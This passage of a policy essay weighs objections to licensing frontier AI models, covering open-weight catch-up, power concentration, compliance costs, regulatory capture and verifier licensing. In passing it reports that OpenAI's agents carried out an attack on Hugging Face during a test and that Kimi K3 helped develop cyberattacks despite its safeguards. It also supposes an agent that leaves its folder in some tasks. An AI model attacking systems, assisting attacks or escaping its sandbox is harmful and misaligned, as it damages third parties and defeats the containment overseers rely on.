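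Falcon is a poor example of a frontier model, though. Its developers trained it on 384 A100 chips for 60 days, or about 6 × 10^23 operations at the chips' rated speed, which is less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. The falling cost of a given ability is a better argument. If costs fell as fast as they did for image classifiers, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about eight and a half years, and the forecast Salvador cites implies a much faster fall. A licence therefore can't keep an ability scarce for ever. But the newest models have remained expensive, so a regulator who kept raising the threshold could still cover the models that people understand least.

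The two authors have since shortened their estimate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written shortly before the executive order of June 2026, puts the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most. They want governments to invest in resilience instead, such as helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws and improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders came to rely on them.

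Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. They admit that the US government has a poor record on resilience, partly because resilience requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate. Delay and resilience therefore work best together, since a delay greatly helps a hospital that needs three months to fix its software but does nothing for one that never fixes it.

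### Whether it would concentrate power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), which grew out of a critical review of Anderljung and colleagues' paper, raises a different objection. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer, because nobody can guarantee that users of either will do no harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee would have to limit the public to a narrow service, while a few companies kept the full model.

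Howard argues that if AI became extremely powerful, the licensed companies would have an advantage over everyone else, including the government that regulates them. Other people would then try to steal the model or take control of the companies and the licensing board, which he thinks could become "the most powerful group in the world". He would rather regulate uses, for instance by requiring disclosure and sometimes a safety check before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also support open models, so that more people could look for dangers and build defences.

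Power is already concentrated even without licensing, as Howard acknowledges when he describes the advantages Google gets from its data, chips and data centres. Licensing could make this worse, but a regulator could also attach conditions that spread power, such as access for independent researchers.

His preference for regulating uses depends on the claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that claim. OpenAI's agents carried it out during one of the company's own tests, so a rule that covered only customers' uses would not have applied.

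The claim that nobody can stop unlicensed developers is in some tension with the claim that licensed ones would have a monopoly. Both can be partly true if universities and honest start-ups obey the law while thieves and foreign governments ignore it. This becomes more likely as the licensing threshold falls, because a lower threshold covers more of the developers who would obey.

Howard still favours openness. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he responds to companies that want to slow recursive self-improvement by suggesting that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but give everyone else access. He argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That doesn't follow, since a competitor could use the model to build a better one and take the lead. His suggestion would, however, put the main burden on the leading company, whereas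 a licence may burden its challengers more. He adds that he doesn't want to slow this research and would "open it up and democratize it".

### What a newcomer would pay

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work. Guha and colleagues warn that a rule may fail to reduce the harm it targets or may conflict with other goals. They think licensing is especially likely to conflict with competition.

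Drug development offers evidence from a licensed industry. A study by Wouters, McKee and Luyten put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion, based on only 63 of the 355 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Few newcomers can raise that much. But the figure doesn't show how much of the cost is due to licensing, because a careful company would run many of the same trials without a regulator. Frontier AI is expensive to develop even without a licence, so a similar compliance cost would add to an already high barrier to entry.

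Research on licensed occupations comes closer to isolating the effect of a licence. Guha and colleagues cite a 2015 White House report finding that licensing reduces employment in licensed occupations and lowers the wages of similar unlicensed workers. Other studies they cite found that service improved when states began to license health workers, although there is some evidence that each further requirement improves quality less. Licensing can therefore both protect incumbents and help customers. For AI, this suggests a short list of well-chosen requirements would be better than a long one.

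To spare newcomers, the FRONTIER Act would impose more duties on larger developers. A university or start-up that has never started a training run above 10^26 operations would have no duties as a developer, and a frontier developer in the lowest tier would need no audit. But a small company can build an important model. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

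Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the FRONTIER Act, a model licence or a frontier audit would cost. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* discusses estimates for a much broader California rule on risk assessments by businesses that process personal information. The first-year total ranges from $89 million to $354 million, depending on how many businesses the rule covers, and assumes an average labour cost of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. These estimates are of little use for frontier AI, where the checks need scarce specialists and only a few companies would pay for the work.

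Invented figures can at least show which developers would feel the cost most. Suppose the compliance audit and related paperwork cost $5 million a year, and an IVO raises the total to $25 million for a very large developer.

| Developer that only just enters the tier | Average AI spending per year | Average revenue per year | Compliance bill | Share of spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
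| Large | $333 million | $17 million | $5 million | 1.5% | 30% |
| Very large | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $25 million | 0.75% | 1.5% |

The smaller company pays proportionately more, so the critics are right that the cost favours larger developers. But another $5 million is unlikely to deter investors who already fund $333 million of AI spending a year. State fees could add to the cost. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York both charge large frontier developers to help pay for administering their laws. A state could avoid favouring the biggest companies by setting such a fee in proportion to AI spending.

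Waiting for permission could cost much more than an audit. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that developers recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose Heron's developer is a newcomer and Heron would earn $100 million a month for ten months before a rival overtakes it. A two-month review would cost the developer $200 million. An established company could keep selling its previous model for, say, $60 million a month while it waited, so the same review would cost it only $80 million.

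This is a serious objection to Salvador's licence. It is less serious for the NSA review in the American AI Security Act, because that review has a deadline. It doesn't apply to the ordinary duties in the FRONTIER Act, which wouldn't hold up a release.

### How long a licence could delay an ability

If a regulator holds back a closed model, the public may soon get similar capabilities from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capabilities.

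The gap seems somewhat longer for cyberattacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

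These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, however, if testers run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, did far worse than the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3 still beat an earlier Chinese open model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

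If R is how long officials hold back a closed model and L is how long open developers take to match it, then

delay before the public can get the ability = the smaller of R and L

A one-month review delays the ability by a month. A permanent refusal delays it by perhaps four to seven months, unless the government can also stop open developers. Licensing might itself change how long open developers take to catch up. They can train their models on closed models' answers, so they might take longer to match a model they can't use. But a refusal might lead foreign governments and companies to spend more on catching up.

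A delay is worth having if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw that exists in many computer systems, and that defenders with early access fix a share r of the remaining systems every month. After L months, the share still vulnerable is

(1 − r)^L

If defenders fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 66% of the original total are still vulnerable after four months and 48% after seven. If they fix 30% a month, the figures are 24% and 8%. In this example, faster repairs help more than three extra months of delay, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience and the case for giving defenders the model before the public. AISI has warned that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months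 ago*.

The calculation is different when a licence is meant to assure reliable behaviour. A customer who buys a licensed Heron still gets an agent that has passed its test, even if a worse one is available abroad. But refusing a licence can do harm if customers switch to a worse agent. Suppose the regulator refuses Heron because it leaves its folder in 2 tasks out of 1,000, while an unlicensed agent built on an open model does so in 5. If half of Heron's customers switch to that agent and the rest use none, there will be 2.5 breaches for every 1,000 tasks Heron would have done, compared with 2 if the regulator had approved it. With these figures, a refusal reduces breaches only if fewer than 40% of customers switch.

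Some customers are willing to use foreign open models. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of law and security, reports that Chinese open models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers choose among many models, so its users may be unusually ready to switch. The article partly attributes this growth to American efforts to deny technology to China, but the models are also much cheaper, which may explain much of it.

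*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the restrictions of June 2026 pushed companies and governments to look for AI that nobody else can switch off. That is plausible, but a search for alternatives is not evidence that developers have moved. Nor would a developer necessarily escape a licence by moving. The FRONTIER Act would cover any company in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a frontier model, so it could reach a foreign developer that sells to Americans. The act would be far less effective against a foreign developer that posts a free model online and does no business in the United States.

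### Capture and favouritism

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Guha and colleagues cite research linking political spending by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health occupations. Kapoor and Narayanan saw AI companies' lobbying for licences in 2023 as an attempt at regulatory capture. Some supporters of regulation were also wary of licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing alone is insufficient, especially if it covers only the most capable systems, as Altman had suggested.

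Capture alone doesn't explain the companies' later conduct. When officials began deciding on releases in 2026, OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, and Anthropic drafted a bill that would require a judge's approval for a suspension. Large companies may want a licence whose terms they helped to write but dislike one that officials control. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to keep developers from controlling the requirements, but leaving developers unregulated would give them even more control.

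Political favouritism is a harder objection to answer, because officials may want something unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration that vets models can extract concessions from developers, who earn nothing from a model until the administration approves it. It gives the example of China, where officials introduced an algorithm registry as a light requirement, then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety.

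The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with free-market groups, similarly fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, a LessWrong post from the summer of 2026, notes that officials cleared about 100 American companies to use Mythos while others waited. Even if officials had a good reason for each choice, companies left off the list had no published standard to appeal to.

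Ball thinks the administration itself didn't know what would satisfy it. If so, officials would tend to refuse every request. The usual remedy is to publish the test, give reasons for each refusal and allow an appeal to a court. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also wants a standard process and remedies proportionate to the problem. The Center for American Progress would add disclosure to Congress and possibly let Congress override a restriction.

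A court would need to know what a developer stands to lose. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that a licensing law should define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model, because due process protects that interest. If Heron's developer spends $1 billion on training with the regulator's permission, the law should specify whether that spending entitles it to a hearing before the regulator refuses a release. These protections can't prevent all abuse, but they would make abuse easier to detect and reverse.

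### Which objections also apply to verifiers

A government that licenses only verifiers avoids some of these problems, because developers don't need permission to release a model. Others remain, and some move to the verification market.

| Objection | If the state licenses models | If the state licenses only verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Open and foreign developers escape | A refusal delays an ability only until they match it | No model has to wait, but theirs may go unchecked |
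| Newcomers face higher costs | They pay for tests and lose sales while they wait | They pay for audits, and new testing firms must win a licence |
| Industry captures the regulator | Developers influence what a model must do | Developers and established verifiers influence what counts as a good check |
| Officials play favourites | They can hold back a particular company's model | They can license friendly verifiers and reject or remove strict ones |

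A company can help create the checks that apply to it. A New York City law requires employers to have an independent auditor test hiring software for bias. Guha and colleagues report that Pymetrics, which sold such software and had published its own auditing tool, worked with a political strategy firm to get the law passed. Pymetrics had also framed the questions for an audit of its own product. A developer with that much influence over the rules for IVOs could get an easy assessment even if it could not choose its verifier.

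The FRONTIER Act also carries a risk of political control, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses IVOs. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could license only verifiers hostile to that developer, though this would be slower and more visible than refusing to approve a release. The yearly report to Congress on the verification market might expose such a pattern.

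The critics are more willing to accept supervised auditing than licences for models. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* favours incident reporting and outside audits with government oversight, because these would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically expanding their own capacity. Kapoor and Narayanan count auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate support.

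Accounting offers a precedent for this. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors and inspects their work. Guha and colleagues cite research finding that these inspections improved audit quality. Yet the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. It reviewed more than 800 audits that year, whereas frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator could re-examine most of the IVOs' assessments.
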